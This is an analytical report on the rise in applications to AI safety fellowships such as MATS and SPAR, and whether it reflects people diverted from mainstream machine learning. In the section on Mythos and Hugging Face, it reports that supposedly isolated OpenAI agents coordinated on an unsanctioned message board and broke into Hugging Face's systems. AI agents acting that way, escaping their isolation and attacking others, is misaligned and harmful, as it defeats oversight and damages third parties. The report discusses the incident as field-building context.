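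Up to 37% of fellows would have been doing alignment research without MATS. The figure could be lower because the summary says fellows could give several answers, although the question told them to pick one. This group is large partly because MATS wanted people who already knew something about the field. It had told prospective applicants that the ideal candidate knew the material in an introductory alignment course and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risk. Rejected applicants may have included more people who were new to the subject.

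The survey asked about one winter, which is a particular problem for students because someone who would have been taking classes could later have entered either field. It also asked only about the absence of MATS. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship instead, or done PhD research if Astra didn't exist either. A student who had already left machine learning because of a public warning would probably have answered "alignment research", so the survey would not record that diversion.

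MATS's summer 2026 applicants answered a related question about how long they had already been involved in AI safety or security. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports readable answers from 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants. MATS could use those answers to estimate how many applicants were new to the field, but the analysis doesn't give the distribution of answers.

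### Where alumni went

MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. A 2024 MATS survey gave a similar figure, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni from the first four programs, answered it, according to Richards. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing independent alignment research. One person was working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful.

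Based on the 72 respondents, there were about 157 alumni in total. The true share of alumni working on alignment was between 36%, if none of the other 85 did, and 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

MATS later reported that its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Combined with the 80% figure, that would mean about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, far more than the one in 72 from the earlier survey. Either more alumni have moved into capabilities since 2024, or that survey missed some who already had.

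A newer survey, from 2025, is less useful for counting destinations. MATS (2026) warns that its 123 respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than the average alumnus. The table of destinations also looks wrong. It lists all 18 respondents from one group at frontier AI companies and 94% of the same group at AI safety organizations, while the text puts the share at safety organizations at roughly 50–80% across cohorts.

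More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety. Some might otherwise have joined a capabilities team at a rival company, which would be a clear diversion from mainstream machine learning. Others might have applied directly to Anthropic's safety teams, and the 35% figure does not distinguish between the two groups.

Kairos has tried harder than most programs to show that it caused its participants' moves into safety work. It identified roughly 80 people who had taken full-time safety jobs by having an AI agent search for everyone in its program records and staff check each match by hand. Staff counted only jobs at organizations they considered committed to the mission. Kairos attributes a large fraction of these moves mainly to its own work because its programs reach people early, many of the 80 had been through no other AI safety program, and surveys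 before and after its programs support this view.

These are reasonable arguments, but they don't rule out other routes. Someone who went only through SPAR might have gone through a different program if SPAR had turned them down. Surveys before and after a program can detect a change in plans but can't show that the plans would have stayed the same without it. Even if Kairos is right about all 80, they could have come from law or biology as easily as from machine learning.

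Coefficient Giving, which funds Kairos, surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers. The respondents already worked on major global risks or seemed likely to, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Over 60% named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors, 80,000 Hours reports. Some of them might have chosen the same career without that project, and the survey didn't include people who had encountered the same projects but chosen other work.

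None of these figures has a comparison group, because programs keep in touch with the people they admit and have little reason to track applicants they reject. MATS's 80% would reflect a small effect if 75% of equally strong rejected applicants also ended up in AI safety, and a very large one if only 20% did.

### The dispute between Habryka and Kidd

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, thinks MATS increasingly admits machine learning researchers with little understanding of AI risk. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks its fellows have been getting better. They argued about this in the comments on Kidd's 2025 post.

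Kidd had written that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka replied that the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He allowed that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but said they contributed less to the field. He thought this was because safety programs had become a route to some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world, and so attracted people who wanted those jobs.

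Kidd answered that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently improved. He rejected Habryka's claim about half the fellows but agreed that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy. Most mentors wanted people who could do research well, and Kidd called this "a feature, not a bug".

Both accounts make it more likely that people in recent cohorts, rather than early ones, would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning, because both describe people with the skills for it. Another commenter guessed that early MATS cohorts were largely people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that later cohorts had more newcomers because most of those people had already applied. If so, most early fellows would have entered AI safety anyway.

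Habryka and Kidd disagree about whether such a diversion would last. Kidd counts a good machine learning researcher who spends a career on safety experiments as diverted, whatever they think about extinction. Habryka expects many of these people to follow pay and prestige, and some to go on to build more powerful systems. His account also counts against the idea that professors' warnings brought them in, since a student who changed careers because of Hinton should be able to say what Hinton was worried about.

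Mentor ratings don't clearly support either trend. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), the average rating out of 10 covers technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
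| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

When Kidd and Habryka were arguing, only the first three of these cohorts had finished, and their ratings were flat. The 9.0 cohort was rated higher, but MATS warns that it used different instruments to measure quality in different cohorts. The mentors also changed between cohorts, and Habryka's complaint was partly that newer mentors valued the wrong things. The rating for safety knowledge alone wouldn't help much, since MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all four.

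MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) lends Habryka some support. In all three cohorts where it compared coding scores with ratings for commitment to the mission, fellows with higher scores tended to get lower ratings. The correlations were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But the selection process could produce this pattern by itself. A weak coder needs some other strength to get in, such as an obvious commitment to safety, so the two qualities can be inversely related among fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants.

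The best outside account is *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, by a former fellow who attended in both 2023 and 2025. Lermen called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", having met people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed that most fellows were very concerned about it. Lermen also thought the quality of fellows had slipped slightly, although the 2023 cohort had included more very incompetent people. Habryka's estimate of half therefore looks too high, but a noticeable minority of fellows probably came mainly for the research or the career.

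MATS has since started to test applicants' views. In summer 2026, it asked them to rank AI risks and scored how closely their rankings matched its own. Of the applicants in the top fifth by this score, 15.1% were wanted by at least one research stream, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Applicants who share MATS's priorities therefore do better, but someone could learn the expected ranking without caring about the risks.

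### Why organizations can't absorb most juniors

A person who trains in AI safety and can't find a job there may go into mainstream machine learning. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what limited hiring, and found that the main problem was a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so an organization with money to hire may have nobody to train new hires. It then looks for people who need almost no supervision, which rules out most recent graduates.

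The shortage also makes a bad hire more harmful. Employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from someone they trust. Fellowships provide this evidence, so an applicant rejected by every fellowship also loses one of the main ways to impress an employer. Even three months with a mentor is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

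Frontier AI companies also have jobs putting safety methods into their products. They mostly fill these with their existing engineers, because the work requires years of industry experience and familiarity with the company's systems.

AI tools have raised the skill requirements further. Interviewees said that juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would catch, leaving others to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

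MATS describes the findings as impressions, and it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are valuable. But evidence beyond the interviews also points to a shortage of supervisors. Applicants to MATS far outnumber its places, and most of its mentors in winter 2023–24 said supervising took time from their own research.

Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to rejected applicants. MATS had turned down thousands of people by summer 2026, but only 569 of that summer's applicants had applied before, so most of those rejected evidently hadn't reapplied. They may have joined another safety program, started a PhD or stayed in their existing job. Those who came closest to getting in are a particular concern, since the skills MATS selects for are also useful to companies building more powerful AI.

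### Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line

MATS could estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program.

A study comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would have to choose the right cutoff. In summer 2026, a score decided who could apply to individual MATS streams, but reaching the threshold didn't secure a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) reports that no stream ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced on the empirical track in the normal way. Comparing them with people just below the threshold would therefore mean comparing two groups of rejected applicants. MATS also made exceptions, such as advancing 14 other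 people for their coding scores. The published scores are also puzzling, because the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally averaged 0.06, while the people rejected at that stage averaged 1.78.

The cutoff between an offer and the waiting list allows a better comparison. Streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Within each stream, MATS could compare the lowest-ranked people who got offers with the highest-ranked people on the waiting list. The analysis should keep anyone who later moved off the list in the waitlisted group, because those who move up may differ from those who don't. Better still, mentors could mark candidates they considered equally strong and choose between them at random.

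Two years later, the results might look like this invented example:

| Main work after two years | Waitlisted | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 60% | 80% |
| Mainstream machine learning | 30% | 15% |
| Something else | 10% | 5% |

Here, 60 of every 100 people with offers would have worked in AI safety anyway. The offer brought in another 20, about 15 of them from mainstream machine learning. The 15 is a net figure, so the table would look the same if the program had diverted 18 people from machine learning and sent three others into it from outside the field.

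One round would be too small for a firm answer, because with 63 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 14 points. Four rounds of the same size would halve that margin, and MATS now runs three a year. If MATS kept its rankings from 2024, it might get a first result before 2028 by looking up those applicants now, using public profiles and the same kind of search and manual check that Kairos used. The people sorting jobs into safety and mainstream work should go by what each person does, without knowing who got an offer.

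MATS already tracks its alumni's publications, so tracking those of waitlisted applicants too would take only modest extra work. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) notes that older cohorts have had longer to publish. Comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants from the same round would help with this problem, because both groups would have had equal time.

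The comparison would apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest fellows might have entered AI safety without MATS, and much weaker applicants might not have benefited from a place. Some waitlisted applicants would join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option, which could be much smaller than the combined benefit of safety programs.

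Comparing applicants on either side of the MATS admissions cutoff couldn't measure the effect of public warnings. Someone who left a machine learning PhD because of Hinton's warnings could be on either side, and would count as having entered AI safety anyway if they got there without MATS. Identifying such people would require asking applicants what they had planned to do and what changed their plans.

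## Other causes of the rise: AI progress, incidents, money and the job market

Many of the people who applied to Kairos's programs in 2026 said that recent events had triggered their interest in AI safety. Kairos's examples are Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking, and a break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face. Both came between SPAR's January and August deadlines, so they may explain part of the jump from 2,400 to 6,000 applications. They can't explain any growth before 2026, but progress in AI, new funding, a poor job market for programmers and the commercial value of safety research have had longer to take effect.

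### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could fix their software before such abilities spread.

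In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident gave people who had dismissed loss of control as science fiction a real case to consider.

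| Date in 2026 | What happened | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | SPAR's spring round closed | 2,400 |
| 18 January | MATS's summer round closed | 2,210 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos | |
| 7 June | MATS's autumn round closed | – |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 18 August | SPAR's fall round closed | 6,000 |
| 6 September | MATS's winter round closed | – |

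SPAR took applications for the spring round from 17 December to 14 January, according to its *Research program for AI risks*, so applicants in that round could not have been reacting to either event. The 2025 fall round opened on 27 July. If the 2026 fall round opened at about the same time, the break-in happened shortly before or during its application period.

Application counts from MATS could help separate the effects of the two events, because its autumn deadline fell between them, but MATS doesn't appear to have published the counts for its autumn or winter rounds. If Mythos drew in many people, the autumn pool should be well above the previous summer's 2,210. If the break-in mattered more, most of the rise should have come in the winter round.

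Applicants' stated motives are more direct evidence than the dates, but Kairos gives no figure beyond "a lot of people". If a third of the August applicants named one of the two events, that would be 2,000 people, more than half of the increase of 3,600. But some of them would have applied anyway. People remember recent news best, and applicants may mention it to show that they follow the field, so January applicants might have named whatever had happened the previous autumn.

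Kairos could correct for this by asking each person when they first considered working on AI safety and what triggered their interest. Someone who had read about the subject for two years and applied after Mythos may simply have applied sooner than planned.

### Progress in AI and the growth of the whole field

Progress in AI could raise applications even without an incident. A student who sees a chatbot learn to do homework it used to get wrong can tell that the technology is improving quickly, and may start to wonder where it will lead. It is hard to test this explanation by checking whether applications rise after a model release, because companies release new models so often that almost any rise will follow one.

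First-stage applications to MATS hardly changed between April 2025 and January 2026, although AI kept improving. This doesn't fit the idea that applications rise steadily as models improve. People may instead react to progress in bursts, when something such as an incident makes them notice it. In that case, progress and incidents are parts of the same cause.

Progress in AI should also draw students to mainstream machine learning, so that field's growth is a useful baseline. If both fields grew equally fast, the rise in AI safety applications could just reflect the popularity of AI.

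Enrollment in some AI degrees has grown very quickly. MIT's major in artificial intelligence and decision making grew from 37 students in 2022–23 to 328 in 2025–26, according to The College Fix's *Universities report boom in AI courses, degrees amid surging employer demand*. That is almost ninefold in three years, faster than any estimate of growth at MATS. But the major was new, so it started with few students and grew as more year groups could choose it. Some of its students would have studied computer science a few years earlier. The University of California San Diego's AI major enrolled more than 150 first-year students, but it is also new, so there is no earlier enrollment from which to calculate growth.

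Conference papers are a steadier baseline. In Silva and Oduro's data, ten AI conferences accepted 10,736 papers in 2023 and 20,160 in 2025, which is growth of 1.37 times a year. Over three years, that rate would give a rise of about 2.6 times:

1.37 × 1.37 × 1.37 ≈ 2.6

Applications to MATS rose 4.8-fold between the summers of 2023 and 2026, or about 3.1-fold after correcting for the easier application form. The corrected growth is only about a fifth more than that of the field as a whole, so most of it could have happened without AI safety becoming more popular relative to machine learning.

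This comparison is rough because conference organizers decide how many papers to accept, established researchers write many of them, and a paper appears a year or more after its author chose the subject. Applications to machine learning PhDs would be a better match for fellowship applications, but the 43% rise in completed applications at ELLIS covers a single year, in which the number of interested candidates stayed flat. The baseline is still a reason to be cautious about treating the whole rise at MATS as a shift toward safety. It can't explain the growth at SPAR, where applications grew 2.5 times in seven months.

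### Stipends, places and advertising

More money for AI safety could increase applications in several ways. Stipends let people take part who couldn't afford to work for free, while extra places improve each applicant's chances and bring in mentors on more subjects. A rough rule for whether an application is worthwhile is:

chance of a place × value of the place > cost of applying

The value of the place here means how much better it is than the person's next best option. In an invented example, someone values a fellowship at $6,000 more than that option, and applying takes four hours that they value at $60 each. The application therefore costs them $240, which is worthwhile if their chance of getting in is above 4%. If the program's acceptance rate is 3%, this person doesn't apply. If a donor pays for twice as many places, this person applies, and so do others like them, until the acceptance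 rate falls back toward 4%.

The first three SPAR rounds that Kairos ran fit this pattern. Places and applications grew together, and the acceptance rate stayed at about 17% or 18%. But the rounds also fit the opposite explanation, that Kairos added projects because more people wanted to join. Iliad, which runs research programs in the mathematics of alignment, announced three extra funded cohorts for 2026 partly because of its "current applicant count and quality", according to *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships*. So when places and applications rise together, the increase in places could be a cause of the increase in applications, an effect of it, or both.

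Higher stipends are a poor explanation for the growth at MATS. The program paid $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 the following winter. Its summer 2026 stipend was $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. Applications rose several-fold while hourly pay fell, even before inflation. MATS has since raised the stipend to $19,200, or about $40 an hour, and also provides $24,000 for computing, plus free housing and food. This could attract more applicants to the winter 2027 round, which would make any effect of Mythos or the break-in harder to see.

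Stipends explain even less of the jump at SPAR, which is part-time and unpaid. SPAR could still benefit indirectly, because people can use it to prepare for paid programs and jobs, which have multiplied. Anthropic has run its fellowship since early 2025. OpenAI's safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Some of the new money isn't for beginners. For example, the Anthropic Residency is a paid placement that cleverhack describes as being for established technical leaders.

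Kairos's two-year, $50 million grant was probably too late to have caused much of the jump, since Kairos announced it in the same post as the August application count. But Kairos had decided to expand in February, partly because more funding was available, and by the announcement its staff had quadrupled since January. More staff can do more recruiting, and the grant should have a larger effect on applications in 2027. It is also paying for careers outside research. Kairos was advertising ten jobs at once, with base salaries starting at $105,000, so students choosing a field now have more reason to think they will find work in AI safety.

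Advertising increasingly reaches people who weren't looking for AI safety. In August 2026, *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme* (Kamuri, 2026) advertised the London fellowship and its £15,000 stipend on Opportunities for Youth, a general website for scholarships and internships. The site's popular pages at the time included a UNICEF internship and a free cybersecurity course. Some readers of such sites will apply for anything that is funded and open to them. They count as applicants to an AI safety program, but they may know little about the subject and would probably not otherwise have gone into machine learning research.

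### Fewer jobs for programmers

Many computer science graduates are struggling to find work. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. Philosophy and art history graduates were more likely to have jobs. Job postings for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022, and companies such as Microsoft and Google now use AI to write much of their code.

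A bad job market makes a fellowship more attractive by making the alternatives worse. Someone who has sent out hundreds of job applications without a reply gives up very little to spend three months at MATS, compared with someone who has an offer from Google. The timing also fits fairly well, since the decline in advertised jobs began shortly before applications to AI safety programs began rising sharply.

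People often cite falling enrollment as a sign of the same problem. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year institutions and 10.4% in graduate programs, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18.4% of their students and graduate programs lost 27.1%, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).

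The two-year figures imply that most of the undergraduate decline came in 2026 and most of the graduate decline in 2025:

| | Fall 2025 (implied) | Fall 2026 | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | about −7% | about −12% | −18.4% |
| Graduate | about −19% | −10.4% | −27.1% |

The difference suggests that graduate programs had a separate problem. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) covers all US graduate programs in science, engineering and health. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of full-time master's students on temporary visas fell by 26%, from 150,855 to 112,205, while the number of US citizens and permanent residents rose by about 8%. If computer science followed the same pattern, much of its graduate decline in 2025 came from losing foreign students and is weak evidence of how Americans viewed the field.

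Limits on student loans may have contributed in 2026. Palmer and Knott (2026) note in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that new caps on graduate borrowing took effect that academic year, but the Clearinghouse can't yet tell whether they reduced enrollment. The 2026 figures may change in January because only about 46% of institutions had sent in data.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the enrollment figures wouldn't show that anyone had moved into AI safety, because the Clearinghouse counts students by subject and doesn't follow those who choose another. Undergraduate enrollment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year institutions in the same fall, so some would-be programmers may be training as nurses. Hollingsworth and Forster found that computer science graduates were increasingly getting jobs at smaller businesses that wanted help using AI. One graduate, Jack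 Zemke, went to a civil engineering firm and then an AI startup.

The enrollment decline also came too late to explain the rise in applications. Students graduating now mostly chose their subject during the coding boom, so a large number are competing for few jobs. A smaller intake in 2025 and 2026 will mean fewer computer science graduates from about 2029. If fellowships still recruit mainly from that group, the decline could eventually reduce applications.

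### Mathematicians who may leave academia

AI has also made academic mathematics look less secure. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. During that time, AI companies had announced a series of major results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow.

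Mathematicians who leave the field have a fairly easy route into AI safety. Iliad's fellowships require mathematical skill more than experience with AI, and its fall 2026 fellowship provided $6,000 a month for travel and housing, according to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. Mathematicians are also more likely than most people to have seen AI do something they thought only experts could do, which may both push them out of their field and make them worry about AI.

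But a lower chance of staying in mathematics could mean a fall from 90% to 80%, and the survey didn't ask where people would go instead. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the free-text answers they received. In these, one person was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and thought they could make a difference. Another wondered about studying something more applied, and a third planned to carry on with mathematics while preparing for a change.

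Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. It also closed after the year's last SPAR and MATS deadlines, so if many mathematicians move into AI safety, the first signs should appear in later rounds, as more applications to Iliad and a larger share of MATS applicants choosing the theory track.

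Most people who turn to AI safety because of trouble in software development or mathematics come from outside machine learning, so they add to demand but aren't evidence for the claim of diversion.

### Safety research as a useful skill

Some people may have entered AI safety because it became a good career, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop, is the clearest example of commercially valuable safety work. After only its first stage of training, a language model just continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. The technique makes it far better at doing what a user asks.

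Companies have also found uses for other safety research. One participant in Anthropic's fellowship developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic says the method became a key component of the safeguards on its released models. Companies that want to sell AI to banks or hospitals need people who can do such work. Over a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined its staff.

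Commercial usefulness should have had a gradual effect from late 2022, and a stronger one in subjects companies can use. The conference papers fit this prediction. Most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, and very few were on scheming or dangerous capabilities. However, the popular subjects are also easier to study with a university's resources, and many researchers choose them because they worry about catastrophe.

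Habryka's complaint that MATS attracts people who want prestigious jobs is further evidence for this cause. Kairos, however, has seen more people drop out of university to work on AI safety or campaign for politicians who care about it, which are strange choices for someone who mainly wants a secure, well-paid career. But Kairos looks most closely at its most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth at SPAR, and they may be more committed than the average applicant.

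Of the competing causes, this one is the most likely to divert people from other work. Someone choosing between a safety team and a product team at an AI company would probably be doing mainstream machine learning if the safety team didn't exist. Unless a survey asked why they had moved, they would look the same as someone Hinton had persuaded.

Whether such a move slows AI development is a separate question. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that better safety work might just let companies advance faster. A university group organizer replied that there are so few safety researchers that training one would probably be worth it even if it meant accidentally training one capabilities researcher. The commenter wasn't convinced, and wanted a program to encourage people to leave if they were making things worse.

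MATS could keep asking applicants to rank the risks from AI, and publish how the answers change, to measure how much safety careers appeal to people who aren't worried about catastrophe. If a growing share of skilled applicants ranked catastrophic risks near the bottom, that would suggest that pay, prestige or interesting problems were attracting them. An anonymous survey after admissions decisions would be more reliable, because applicants would gain nothing by giving the ranking MATS prefers.

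## Whether prominent academics' public stances drew students in

Some students probably entered AI safety because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or another famous academic warned about AI, but nobody has shown that many did. Talks and articles about AI risk can change what people say they believe, at least briefly. No published survey or experiment connects a particular academic's warning to students' applications. There are also signs that many students were worried before their professors were. If so, the warnings may have done more to make the subject respectable than to persuade students.

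### Four steps from a warning to a new researcher

For a public warning to divert a student into AI safety, four things have to happen:

1. The student hears the warning.
2. It changes what the student believes about AI.
3. The new belief changes what the student applies for.
4. Without the warning, the student would have gone into mainstream machine learning.

Each step loses people. In an invented example, there are 10,000 computer science students. Of these, 80% hear a warning, a tenth of those who hear it become more worried, 5% of the newly worried apply to a safety program, and a quarter of those applicants would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning:

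10,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 10 people

At a rate of ten in 10,000, a million students would yield 1,000 people, almost half as many as applied to MATS for summer 2026. AI safety is so small that a warning could noticeably change the field even if it influenced very few of the people who heard it. The largest existing surveys cover only a few hundred students, too few to detect an effect of that size.

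Programs don't publish what applicants would otherwise have done, so the fourth step is mostly guesswork. There is more evidence on the other three.

### Hearing the warnings

Computing students who followed the news in 2023 would almost certainly have seen the warnings about AI. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter in March. When the Statement on AI Risk came out on 30 May, Goudarzi (2023) introduced it to readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as "yet another warning". The number of warnings makes it hard to credit any one of them, or any one person, with drawing students in.

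Researchers seem to have become more aware of the subject. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. In a later survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 70% of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, a stricter test than having heard of it. The two samples differ, and only about 10% of those Field contacted replied, so some of the gap could come from who chose to answer. The rest could equally be due to ChatGPT or to Hinton's public stance.

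### Whether students believed them

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked Harvard undergraduates in April 2024 whether they agreed with the exact wording of the Statement on AI Risk. About 40% did. Agreement was higher among the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI than among the 175 who hadn't, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

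The survey went to every undergraduate. Of the 326 who replied, 273 passed an attention check. Computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken an AI class agreed more often, so the true figure for Harvard was probably a little under 40%. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped run the survey, and its involvement may have attracted some students who already cared about the subject.

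The result for AI classes has several possible explanations. The classes may make students worry, worried students may sign up for them, or people who like computers may both take AI classes and read more news about AI. The survey also has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether agreement rose after May 2023 or whether the signatures contributed to any rise.

Agreeing with a statement about AI risk also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that someone wants to do safety research. About 109 of the 273 students agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, but when Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, they classified nine answers as extinction and 44 as job loss. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, and very few of them can have gone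 on to apply for a research fellowship.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer to measuring a change of belief. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. People filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event, in which they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded.

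| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates shifted the most, which gives some support to the claim that warnings drew students in, since most students in 2023 were newcomers. But this audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. At most 13 of the 89 people who completed both surveys were students. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came minutes after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to seem convinced. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week.

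The talk also gave its audience much more of the argument than most students got in 2023. Someone who saw a headline about Hinton leaving Google got one sentence of the argument and no answers to questions about it.

Warnings of extinction seem to be a weak way to get the general public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. But AI safety programs don't recruit the average member of the public, and a message that doesn't motivate most people could still work on the few who like difficult technical problems.

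### Whether it matters who gives the warning

To support the claim that prominent academics diverted students into AI safety, the evidence has to show that the same argument persuades students more when someone like Hinton makes it. Some researchers expect this effect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's 2019 argument that experts significantly influence how the public sees the risks of AI.

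The nearest thing to an experiment is the survey by Field. It had 111 respondents, about two-thirds of them academic researchers, and most of the rest worked in industry or AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook;
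- an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the baseline.

Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. Their beliefs barely changed whichever text they read, and the small shift toward concern could have been due to chance.

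This result seems to count against the idea that famous professors change minds, but the survey was too small to rule it out. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each text. For the statement about overstated risks, the difference between two groups' final answers would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would narrow the margin, but could still miss a useful effect.

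The texts also differed in everything else, so Russell's may have done best because of his name, its argument or its sober style. The respondents had often spent years forming their views. Students have had less time to form theirs and may be easier to persuade, since Soares's talk moved newcomers much more than people who knew the subject.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of these risks, has tested news items instead. In its first study, with 500 American and Dutch adults, awareness of extinction risk from AI rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on which item they saw. Its follow-up added items and asked participants to rate their worry from 0 to 10 before and after. These studies show that coverage can affect what people say, but different items make different arguments, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the person quoted.

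Machine learning researchers seem to care who is making an argument. According to Field, Gates found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Students headed for machine learning may share this preference, in which case Hinton and Bengio would probably have persuaded them more easily than a philosopher could.

### What people in the field say influenced them

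Most people seem to drop out at the third step, from belief to application. Gates's interviews illustrate this well because each researcher got 40 to 60 minutes of individual attention. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Half (51%) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said they had done anything new in their work because of it. None of those who acted had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Asking students whether a warning made them "interested" may therefore be a poor way to predict who will apply.

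The best-known survey of career influences is the one Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. University groups came first, as people often mention. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the full ranking from 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed their four most important influences without being shown any options. These are some of the answers:

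| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
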